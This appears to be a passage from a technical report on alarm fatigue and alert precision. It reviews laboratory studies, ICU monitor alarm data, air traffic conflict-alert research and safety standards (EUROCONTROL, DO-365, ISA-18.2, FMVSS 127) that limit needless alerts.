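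The distinction came out of an experiment that Meyer (2001) reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students classified items in a task that resembled running a production line, with help from an on-off warning light. They adjusted partly to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones until the end, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students had to judge.

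Later experiments tested whether the two tendencies are separate. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying simulated drones with a perfect aid, no aid, or an aid that was right 60% of the time and prone either to false alerts or to misses. The results were consistent with separate tendencies. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Rice later tested aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time and found that each kind of error affected both tendencies, although false alarms still mostly damaged compliance and misses mostly damaged reliance.

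Loss of trust would explain the crossover. People who hear many false alarms may conclude that the monitor works poorly and might also miss real events. They then watch the raw data themselves, which protects against misses but takes up the attention the monitor was supposed to free.

Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments steered a cursor while watching for traffic conflicts, and they showed a cry-wolf effect only in some conditions. The alert that produced four false alarms for every miss slowed their responses by about a second when steering was easy, but not when it was hard. Among pilots with a plain on-off alert, response times suggest that compliance was higher with the alert that had more false alarms. Most of those alerts were correct, so pilots had good reason to act on them.

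### Response times in the laboratory

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied precision directly in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. Participants performed a tracking task while a detector occasionally warned them of a danger. They received bonuses and penalties based on how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to warnings, so they were worse off if they dropped the tracking task for a false warning.

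Participants responded quickly when precision was high, but most responses were slow when it was low. At intermediate precision, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. These strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs in the experiment.

A simple calculation shows why a person might switch abruptly instead of slowing down by degrees. Suppose that interrupting the other task costs one point and that a late response to a real danger costs five. An immediate response is worthwhile if

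$$\text{precision} \times 5 > 1$$

which means a precision above 20%. Above that level it pays to respond at once every time, and below it to finish the other task first. Someone who is unsure which side of the line the detector is on may do one on some occasions and the other on others. An average response time would then describe neither.

The participants behaved in the way the payoffs rewarded, so "fatigue" is a misleading word for what they did. Following an instruction to be more vigilant would have lowered their scores. A hospital or control room that wants faster responses has to raise the precision of its alerts, make them easier to check, or accept that other work will suffer.

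In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described a less sensible pattern, probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true. If 75% of alarms are true and people can't tell which ones, someone who responds to a random 75% makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who always responds is right 75% of the time. If only 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches will ignore three-quarters of the real dangers, which is a bad policy wherever missing a danger does much more harm than making an unnecessary check.

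In laboratory experiments, participants get a warning every few minutes and soon learn how often it is right. A night-shift nurse or a security analyst may see a genuine alert once a month, so they have far less evidence for estimating precision. The laboratory results are weak evidence of how well they estimate it.

### Whether an unreliable aid is worse than none

Designers often hear that people do better with no automated aid than with one that is right less than 70% of the time. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon that pooled earlier experiments. According to Ruskin and colleagues, a similar analysis by Rein and others in 2013 put the threshold at 67%. Wickens and Colcombe put it at about 75%.

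The three figures are close, but they come from overlapping research on similar laboratory tasks. Rein and colleagues cautioned that they could not set a minimum reliability for all fields, and that the minimum should depend on the task.

The threshold also reflects how people use an aid, as distinct from how much information it contains. People could ignore a bad aid and do as well as they would alone. They do worse because they keep depending on the aid after it stops being useful, as Meyer's students did. Better training, or a clear statement of how often the aid is wrong, might therefore move the threshold.

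"Reliability" in this research means the share of all decisions that are correct, which is the overall accuracy that proved so uninformative in the example of the million sessions. One of the alerts that Wickens and Colcombe tested had a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, and more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts. These are its scores there and at a lower base rate:

| Base rate | Reliability | Precision |
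|---|---|---|
| 57.5% (the experiment) | 75% | 78% |
| 1% | 71% | 2.6% |

At a base rate of 1%, the alert still passes the 70% test, although 97% of its alerts are needless.

The mix of errors matters even when reliability and base rate are fixed. Wickens and Colcombe compared two on-off alerts that were both 75% reliable. The pilots' own sensitivity (*d′*) was 3.38 with the alert that had more false alarms and fewer misses, and 1.89 with the other. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of this gap. The 70% rule is a rough guide for tasks in which hazards are about as common as harmless cases, and is not a suitable basis for deciding whether to install a monitor for rare hazards.

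### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. That is about one every eight minutes.

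Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances. They checked all seven available ECG traces, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where these existed. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of reviewers agreed 95% of the time.

One patient accounted for 5,725 of the reviewed alarms, or 45%. That patient's heartbeat produced weak signals on most of the traces, which the software repeatedly classified as a slowed or stopped heart. The share of false alarms was also high among the other patients, at about 80% even if all 5,725 of this patient's alarms were false.

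The average conceals large differences between types of alarm:

| Alarm | Reviewed | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

A nurse who assumed that every alarm had the average 89% chance of being false would badly underrate the ventricular fibrillation alarm, which was right about two-thirds of the time. Learning the rate for each type of alarm would work much better, provided the monitor makes the types easy to tell apart.

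True alarms were also often needless. The reviewers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Of the remaining 168, only 12 were for episodes that reached the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes occurred in six patients, and all were life-threatening.

Some of the alarms came from settings nobody had adjusted. One patient had a permanently irregular heartbeat with a rate of about 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the high-rate alarm was set to go off above 130. Over six days, the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the irregular-rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of them.

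Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how anyone responded, so they established that the conditions for alarm fatigue existed but not that it occurred.

### Where "72 to 99%" comes from

Articles about alarm fatigue often begin by stating that 72 to 99% of alarms are false, but the numbers and wording vary between articles. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, write that 80–99% of heart-monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) gives 85–99% for the same combination. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86–99.5% and describes all of these alarms as false. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* gives 72%, also for false alarms.

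Jacques and Williams cite four studies, published between 1994 and 2010. Two took place in children's intensive care units in the 1990s. A third, by Atzema and colleagues, followed emergency patients with chest pain who were at low risk of heart trouble. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, lists 1,762 alarms for that study, of which 0.2% called for action. The top of the range therefore probably reflects patients who had little wrong with them. The bottom resembles results from adult intensive care, where earlier studies found that more than 70% of alarms had no bearing on the patient's safety, though many of those alarms were true.

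The range comes from small studies that covered different patients and used different definitions. Paine and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies, all but one confined to a single hospital, and considered them too dissimilar to average. The share of alarms that required action ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. A careful version of the popular claim is that in most hospital studies, between about two-thirds and nearly all alarms needed no action.

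### How quickly nurses respond

Few researchers have measured whether needless alarms slow nurses down. In a review of studies up to April 2015, Paine and colleagues found only two that related the number of alarms to response time.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room. They selected alarms that could have signalled a life-threatening problem and that sounded when no clinician was in the room, then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. For each alarm, they also counted that patient's non-actionable alarms in the two hours before it.

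| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times rose with each step up in the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed and was shortest after the most alarms, but the slow responses became much slower. This resembles the two clusters that Getty and colleagues saw in the laboratory, where people either responded promptly or put the warning off.

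Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, and their study doesn't support a stronger claim. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, and the slowest intensive-care figures are based on 27 alarms. The count also leaves out alarms that a nurse hears from other patients. After a child has set off 80 harmless alarms in two hours, the next one may well be harmless too, in which case the nurse has correctly learned to expect it. The text message sent to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had little besides the earlier alarms to judge by.

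The other study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, covered low-oxygen alarms among adults after orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. Response time was not related to the number of false alarms. If distrust caused the slower responses, false alarms should have mattered most, so this result fits overload or habituation better.

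Bonafide then led a larger study of 100 children and 38 nurses on a ward of the same hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses reached the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal rhythms and slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift.

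Nurses who reach the important alarms in under a minute and leave the rest for ten still notice the alarms but are discounting some of them, apparently with good judgment. However, their judgment may look better than it is, because how quickly they respond can affect which alarms count as actionable. In the earlier study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find low oxygen and treat it, while one who arrives after ten may find that the child has recovered and do nothing. The reviewers could also count alarms that should have led to treatment, which reduces this bias but depends on the cameras showing that something was wrong.

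*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study with far more alarms, reached a similar result. It analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical ones after 132 seconds. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was severe, and for about every five when it was less severe. At those rates, an extra 250 alarms an hour, roughly the difference in technical alarms between early morning and afternoon, would add two seconds for severe alarms and 52 for the others.

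When they are busy, staff seem to respond to severe alarms first and let the others wait. One of the 20 people interviewed compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, while others thought colleagues still reacted fast to severe ones. But staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, which takes no judgement about the patient, and Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true.

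Researchers who ask nurses directly about alarm fatigue have no agreed way to measure it, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not score significantly higher than those who worked fewer. If exposure to alarms were the main cause of fatigue, we would expect a difference, though the sample could easily have missed a small one.

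### Trials of fewer or better-managed alarms

*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) reports that mean response times rose slightly after a programme to reduce needless alarms in two intensive care units, whereas they should have fallen if needless alarms slow people down. The mean went from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit. Only one of the statistical tests, for the adult unit, found a significant change. However, the analysis left out every response slower than 20 seconds, which are the delays that could harm a patient.

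*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found that nurses who received a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and suspended alarms before procedures more often than a control group did. They also had fewer repeated alarms and better response times than before they received it. The response-time result compares the same nurses before and after, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group.

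Removing alarms can also do harm. In a randomised trial that Paine and colleagues reviewed, lowering the limit for low-oxygen alarms from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. Nobody has yet shown in a large controlled trial that fewer needless alarms lead to faster responses to genuine ones. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from laboratory studies and from correlations on wards.

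### Controllers who kept responding

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers. Wickens and colleagues were looking for that effect in the radar study that found 45% of en-route conflict alerts false. The journal version covers 495 alerts from five centres, where the share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%. If false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones, the centres with the most false alerts should have the worst responses.

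For each alert, the researchers used the radar tracks to check whether an aircraft changed its path, how soon it did so, and whether the two aircraft lost separation. Centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect.

Their explanation is that controllers often acted before the alert. In the voice recordings that Allendoerfer and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of the responses to conflicts also came before the alert. A controller who is already watching two aircraft converge doesn't need to believe the alert to act, so past false alerts cannot slow the response.

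Other differences from a hospital may matter too. A controller can check an alert by looking at two symbols on a screen, whereas a nurse may have to walk to another room. Precision at the five centres was between 42% and 72%, compared with 1% on the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. Getty's participants also responded quickly when most warnings were true. Precision may never have been low enough for the controllers to find ignoring alerts worthwhile.

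The study is also too small to rule out a modest effect. About 270 of the alerts were true, an average of 54 per centre. If controllers at a centre typically left 20% of true alerts unanswered, chance could move the measured share by about 11 percentage points either way. The results rule out a collapse in responses at the centres with the most false alerts, but not a decline of a few points.

A bigger limitation is that if controllers usually act first, most true alerts don't test their trust in the alerts. An alert matters most when the controller has overlooked the conflict, and the FAA's recordings contained only three likely cases of this. A cry-wolf effect confined to such cases would barely show in an average over 270 true alerts.

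The findings on controllers are good evidence that frequent false alerts don't necessarily harm the work of skilled people who can see the situation for themselves, but they are much weaker evidence about responders who, like security analysts, rely on the monitor to know where to look.

### Alerts that people can understand

Controllers can usually see why an alert went off, even if they don't need it, as when a climbing aircraft is about to level off below another. In 2007, Lees and Lee tested whether seeing the cause matters to drivers with an imperfect collision warning. They compared random alarms, which had no visible cause, with unnecessary alarms whose cause the driver could see. A car ahead that brakes and then turns off the road could set off the second kind. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while unnecessary alarms tended to increase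 both.

Precision treats false and nuisance alerts alike, since neither is useful when it sounds. For trust, the kind of alert may matter more than the total number. An understandable nuisance alert shows that the sensor works and that the monitor is tracking the right thing, while a random alarm suggests that it isn't.

Whether responders see an alert as a nuisance or as false depends on what they can see and what they know about the monitor. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector that goes off because of burnt toast. The detector has worked correctly, but someone who expects it to detect fires will call this a false alarm. An alert that an engineer would class as a nuisance can therefore damage trust as a false one does if the responder has no way to find its cause. A nurse whose phone shows only a room number can't find the cause, and neither can an analyst whose screen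 shows only "suspicious activity". Knowing the cause doesn't reduce overload, because even an alert that the responder understands takes time to check.

A monitor can give responders more information by grading its alerts, with a strong signal when its confidence is high and a weaker one when it is low. A busy responder could then leave the weak alerts for later. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that graded alerts improved responses when the participants' other task was hard, without affecting that task. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that graded alerts made people more accurate at a visual search, although the participants had no other task.

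Wickens and Colcombe expected similar benefits but did not find them. Each of their pilots used both an on-off alert and a graded one, which added a middle level for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. The middle level was signaled by an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic". In the first experiment, pilots steered slightly worse with the graded alert. They responded to conflicts faster when steering was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second, which had more false alarms, the graded visual alert slowed their responses when steering was hard. Neither experiment showed a general gain in accuracy.

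The design of the middle level may explain some of this. These are the shares of aircraft at each level that were real conflicts in the first experiment:

| Alert level | Aircraft | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 81% |
| Middle | 21 | 48% |
| None | 25 | 28% |

Overall, 57% of the aircraft were real conflicts, so an aircraft that triggered a middle-level alert was slightly less likely to be a conflict than one picked at random. The alert interrupted the pilot and left them the hardest judgements. A middle level can be far more informative when hazards are rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a weak alert is right once in 50 times, a session with a weak alert is 200 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. The analyst can still deal with the strong alerts first.

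Grading also carries a risk that none of these experiments tested. If nearly all weak alerts are needless, responders may stop opening them and so miss a real hazard that gets a weak alert. A mild version of this happened in the Swedish emergency departments, where staff took twelve times as long to confirm the less severe alarms as the severe ones. It was the less severe alarms that waited even longer when the departments were busy.

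## What safety standards require

A safety standard should limit needless alerts if they can slow people down. But the easiest way to meet such a limit is to raise fewer alerts of every kind. The low-altitude warning system at Guam would have passed any test that counted only needless alerts while the FAA was inhibiting its warnings.

Standards limit needless alerts in four main ways. Air traffic guidance sorts recorded encounters by how much an alert was needed. Standards for uncrewed aircraft define zones in which an alert must or must not occur. Refineries and chemical plants limit how many alarms one person receives. Rules for automatic braking include situations in which the car must not brake.

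| Kind of limit | Can a monitor pass by missing more hazards? | Does the assessor need to know intentions? | Does it separate false alerts from nuisances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter categories | No, if the targets for needed alerts also apply | Sometimes, in borderline cases | Yes, but the main target combines them |
| Alert zones | No | No | No |
| Alarms per operator | Yes | No | No |
| Must-not-brake tests | No, if it also has to pass the braking tests | No, the test script fixes them | Only through the choice of scenarios |

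### Five categories of aircraft encounter

EUROCONTROL's (2017) guidelines for short term conflict alert require a control centre to keep nuisance alerts to an "effective minimum", and separately require the same for false alerts. Local circumstances determine the minimum, so two centres can comply with very different numbers of needless alerts. The guidelines are advisory, so the requirements bind only a centre that wants to claim compliance.

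In a second part of the guidelines, EUROCONTROL (2017) recommends that engineers collect recorded encounters between pairs of aircraft, sort them into five categories, and count how many in each category trigger an alert.

| Category | Encounter | Required share alerted | Preferred share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessary | The aircraft lost separation, or a late manoeuvre prevented it | at least 95% | 100% |
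| 2. Desirable | Separation held, but an alert would have usefully drawn attention to a potential conflict | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| 3. Unnecessary | Nobody needed an alert, but the controller would understand why it sounded | no limit | at most 30% |
| 4. Undesirable | There was little threat, and an alert would distract | no limit | at most 1% |
| 5. Void | Bad track data created the encounter, or it was outside the airspace covered | no limit | no limit |

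Categories 3, 4 and 5 together should make up no more than 75% of the alerted encounters, and preferably no more than 50%. In other words, precision should be at least 25%.

EUROCONTROL's categories describe the encounter without considering what the controller already knew. If a controller orders a late turn just before the alert sounds, the encounter is still in category 1 and the alert counts as wanted, even though the controller already knew about the conflict. The FAA's study of voice recordings counted such an alert as unnecessary. EUROCONTROL's method measures whether the monitor detects conflicts but not how often it interrupts a controller who is already dealing with one.

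Intentions matter mostly at the border between categories 2 and 3. EUROCONTROL's 2009 technical guide describes a descending aircraft that is about to level off as planned, when the monitor has no record of its cleared level. Some organisations want an alert because the aircraft would be in danger if it failed to level off, so they put the encounter in category 2. A similar encounter without that danger belongs in category 3. In borderline cases, engineers can ask controllers how much risk deserves an alert, without having to establish what the pilot intended.

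A tuning exercise can involve tens of thousands of encounters, so software first sorts them into categories. It analyses the whole recording, including what happened after the alert. It must use different algorithms from the monitor, and its designers set it to overestimate danger. Engineers then check by hand only the encounters it puts in categories 1 and 2.

### How the sample changes the score

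A monitor can meet the preferred target in every category and still fail the 75% limit, because harmless encounters are so common. Suppose a month of traffic looks like this:

| Category | Encounters | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **Total** | 10,350 | 226 | |

Of the 226 alerts, 180 (80%) are needless. If the engineers add 50 serious encounters from old recordings and the monitor alerts on all of them, the needless share falls to 65% and the monitor passes, even though its settings haven't changed and controllers would still receive 180 needless alerts a month.

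EUROCONTROL advises engineers to search old recordings for serious encounters, since ordinary traffic contains too few to test a monitor properly. Mixing these encounters with ordinary traffic could accidentally make the share of needless alerts look lower than it is in daily use. Under the 2009 guide, engineers avoid this by tuning the monitor on the two sets separately. The share of needless alerts is meaningful to a controller only if engineers calculate it on the ordinary traffic.

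Category 5 holds most of what this report calls false alerts, so the method separates them from nuisance alerts. But the guidance sets no separate limit for them, and the 2009 guide suggests that engineers may need to remove category 5 encounters before tuning, as long as they disclose this when reporting the results. Without that disclosure, a centre with bad radar data could publish good figures for a monitor that raises frequent false alerts.

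### Warning time and tuning

An alert that comes too late still counts towards the 95% target, so EUROCONTROL scores warning time as well. The *adequate* warning time is long enough for the controller to react and speak, and for the pilot to respond and the aircraft to move. The *maximum* is the time available after the last manoeuvre that the monitor could not have foreseen. The target for each encounter is the shorter of the two:

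$$t_{\text{objective}} = \min(t_{\text{adequate}},\; t_{\text{maximum}})$$

Suppose the adequate warning time is 45 seconds, but an aircraft unexpectedly leaves its altitude 25 seconds before the conflict. The target is then 25 seconds, and a monitor that gives 20 seconds of warning provides 80% of the possible warning time.

If an avoiding turn changes when the aircraft are closest, engineers can project the aircraft's courses from before the turn and measure the warning time to the conflict that the turn prevented. Researchers who judge alerts by trajectory also use projected courses in place of the missing outcome.

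Where adequate warning time was available, the average warning must be at least 90% of the adequate time, and no more than 45% of encounters may get less than the adequate time. These limits are loose enough that a monitor could meet both while warning controllers ten seconds late in 45% of encounters. If the adequate time is 45 seconds, warnings of 45 seconds in 55% of encounters and 35 seconds in the rest average 40.5 seconds, which is exactly 90%.

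The 2009 guide describes the tuning procedure:

1. Record about a month of busy traffic, and collect serious encounters from as long a period as possible.
2. Replay the traffic through an offline copy of the monitor, changing the settings to find out which ones affect the number of alerts most.
3. Tune the settings on the ordinary traffic.
4. Test them on the serious encounters. If they need changing, test the new settings on the ordinary traffic again.
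5. Try the monitor in live operation, ask controllers about it, and keep checking it as traffic changes.

When no setting works well for both sets, the guide gives priority to the serious encounters and allows more nuisance alerts. This priority is the main protection against a monitor that scores well by not issuing alerts.

Some needless alerts call for new logic instead of new settings. EUROCONTROL advises against reducing alerts from split tracks by making the monitor wait for more consecutive predictions of a conflict, because this makes the monitor worse overall. Split tracks and military formations, the main problems at Semmerzake, need their own rules. Engineers should write these rules first, since many false alerts can make it hard to tell how well the rest of the monitor works.

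### Putting a number on the "effective minimum"

Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, proposed numerical requirements for conflict alerts after simulating a range of European systems for EUROCONTROL. They found that what counts as a nuisance depends on what a centre wants its monitor to do, and described three strategies:

| Strategy | The monitor should alert if, without the controller, the aircraft would keep |
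|---|---|
| Liberal | less than 50% of the required separation |
| Intermediate | less than 80% |
| Conservative | less than 100% |

Suppose two aircraft at the same height would pass 4.5 miles apart, which is 90% of the five-mile minimum. An alert about them is genuine at a centre with a conservative strategy and a nuisance at the other two. Comparing nuisance counts between centres with different strategies is therefore a poor way to judge whose monitor is better.

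Aveneau and colleagues also set minimum hit rates, such as 95% for conflicts in which the aircraft would keep less than half the separation. But they apply their limit on nuisance alerts to two different proportions. For the conservative strategy, they require the monitor to alert in less than 80% of situations that would not have led to a loss of separation. Their evidence for this requirement is that less than 80% of the simulated monitors' *alerts* came from such situations.

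Suppose there are 100 real conflicts, 95 of which trigger alerts, and 1,000 harmless situations. The first version allows 799 needless alerts, while the second allows 379. The second is probably the intended one, because the simulations support it. The draft requirement confuses a share of harmless cases with a share of alerts, which is a common mistake.

### Zones where an alert must or must not occur

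Nobody on board an uncrewed aircraft can look out of the window, so a detect-and-avoid system warns the remote pilot about other traffic. The main American standard is DO-365, from the aviation standards organisation RTCA. Riedel (2025), in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describes its three zones:

- In the *hazard zone*, the system must alert.
- In the *non-hazard zone*, any alert is a nuisance, and the standard prohibits it.
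- In the *may-alert zone* between them, the system may alert or stay silent.

Three measurements set the boundaries: how close the aircraft will pass horizontally, how far apart they are in height, and how soon they will meet. For warnings about en-route aircraft that transmit their positions, the hazard zone uses 4,000 feet, 450 feet and 35 seconds. The time is a quantity called modified tau:

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,v}$$

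Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft, *v* is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and *D* is 4,000 feet. An aircraft 15,000 feet away and closing at 300 feet per second has a modified tau of 46 seconds, so it is outside the hazard zone. At 10,000 feet, its modified tau is 28 seconds, and it is in the zone if the two aircraft will also pass within 4,000 feet of each other and differ in height by less than 450 feet.

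The pilot should be alerted before the aircraft is due to get too close. According to *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories* (Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues, 2022), a first alert comes about 75 seconds before that point, and a more urgent warning about 25 seconds before it.

The assessor needs only positions and speeds, which a simulation supplies exactly, and doesn't need to know what a pilot intends. The may-alert zone also covers many changes of plan. If another aircraft enters that zone on the way to the hazard zone and then turns away, the assessor accepts either an alert or silence, so it doesn't matter whether the pilot had planned the turn.

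DO-365 defines a nuisance alert differently than an air traffic controller would. If two pilots can see each other and have agreed to pass close together, the standard still requires the system to alert, even though a controller would call the alert a nuisance and neither pilot learns anything from it.

A designer can't meet the standard by letting the system miss more hazards, because the system must alert in the hazard zone. The standard also sets early and late limits for alerts and a minimum average warning time. Alerts are optional in the may-alert zone, so one system could alert about everything there and another about nothing, and both could comply if they met the timing rules. A pilot might find the first system much more tiresome to work with.

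The zones don't separate false alerts from nuisance alerts. If an echo makes the radar report an aircraft that isn't there, the alert logic has worked correctly and the fault is in the sensor. RTCA covers air-to-air radar in a separate standard, DO-366. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA orders based on the current versions of both standards took effect on 26 February 2026. RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) lists DO-365D, the next edition of DO-365, as still in progress in June.

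### A correct silence before a collision

Zones based on the current course can't predict a sudden turn. Theunissen and colleagues reconstructed eight collisions and near-collisions that occurred between 1972 and 2015 and simulated what a DO-365 system would have shown the pilots.

In a near-collision at Lelystad in the Netherlands, both aircraft held a steady course, and the system would have given its first alert more than 100 seconds before they were closest. At Moncks Corner in South Carolina, an F-16 and a small Cessna were going to pass more than a nautical mile apart until the F-16 turned left, about 25 seconds before they would have been closest. The system would have given no early alert, and its urgent warning would have come less than 15 seconds before the collision.

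The display could have helped sooner because it marks the headings that would create a conflict, even when the present heading is safe. The F-16 pilot would have seen a coloured band to the left for 83 seconds before the turn. Theunissen and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the turn, though the pilot would have had to question the controller's instruction to turn left. The display is still a good way to handle unknown intentions, because it shows what would happen for each choice without guessing which way the pilot will turn or raising an alert.

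Riedel also describes a standard for smaller uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3442, that sets no fixed alert times. Developers simulate each encounter with and without the system and calculate a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of a conflict with the system}}{\text{probability of a conflict without it}}$$

If 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a conflict without the system and 20 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. A system that misses more hazards gets a worse ratio, so the measure is hard to cheat. But the standard leaves developers to find alert times that meet the required ratio without "too many" nuisance alerts, which is equivalent to requiring the effective minimum.

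### Limits on alarms per operator

In July 1994, an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 alarms a minute, too many for anyone to read, whether or not they were genuine.

The process industries therefore limit the load on each operator. EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of engineering companies, first appeared in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international IEC 62682 in 2014. The last two recommend similar targets:

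| Measure, per operator position | Recommended target |
|---|---|
| Average rate, very likely acceptable | about 1 alarm per 10 minutes (150 a day) |
| Average rate, maximum manageable | about 2 alarms per 10 minutes (300 a day) |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | less than about 1% |
| Alarms that switch on and off repeatedly | none |
| Alarms that have stayed on for more than a day | fewer than 5 on any day |

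EEMUA 191 also has benchmarks for the number of alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are definitely excessive.

Anyone with an alarm log can check these figures without expert reviewers and without knowing what people intended. The figures also allow rough comparisons with other fields. The intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied had 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day. A nursing position covering two beds would have 374 a day, well above the maximum for a refinery.

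But the log doesn't record misses, so an alarm-rate target doesn't account for them. In the example of the million sessions, the strictest threshold produced 108 alerts and missed 46 of the 100 harmful sessions. The original threshold missed only 5 but produced 10,094 alerts. If those sessions were one day's work, a single analyst could handle the strictest threshold's alerts within the limit of 150, while the original threshold would need 68 analysts. An alarm-rate target would therefore favour the strictest threshold despite its 41 extra misses. The target also doesn't measure whether alerts are genuine, so 100 needless alerts a day would meet it as easily as 100 genuine ones.

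The standards partly make up for this through rationalisation. Before an alarm goes into service, a team has to justify it by recording what causes it, what the operator should do, and what will happen if nobody acts. An alarm with no useful response doesn't qualify. This removes many nuisances at the design stage and gives managers a reason not to delete an important alarm just to improve the average. Rationalisation can't show whether a particular activation was false, a nuisance or genuine.

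The targets for repeating and long-standing alarms help identify some faults, but not their causes. Alarm rates are therefore a good measure of overload but a poor measure of how well the monitor works. A plant needs both alarm rates and a test of whether the alarms catch real hazards.

### Situations in which a car must not brake

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when the system detects an imminent collision. A needless activation on a fast road annoys the driver and may cause a rear-end collision.

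In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued FMVSS 127, a rule that includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches during roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. Each test includes runs with and without the driver braking. The car fails if the automatic system adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration of a freely falling object.

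UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the United States apply, is broader. It requires manufacturers to show that the system avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The scenarios include a car ahead that turns off the road, and a bend with a stationary object beyond it.

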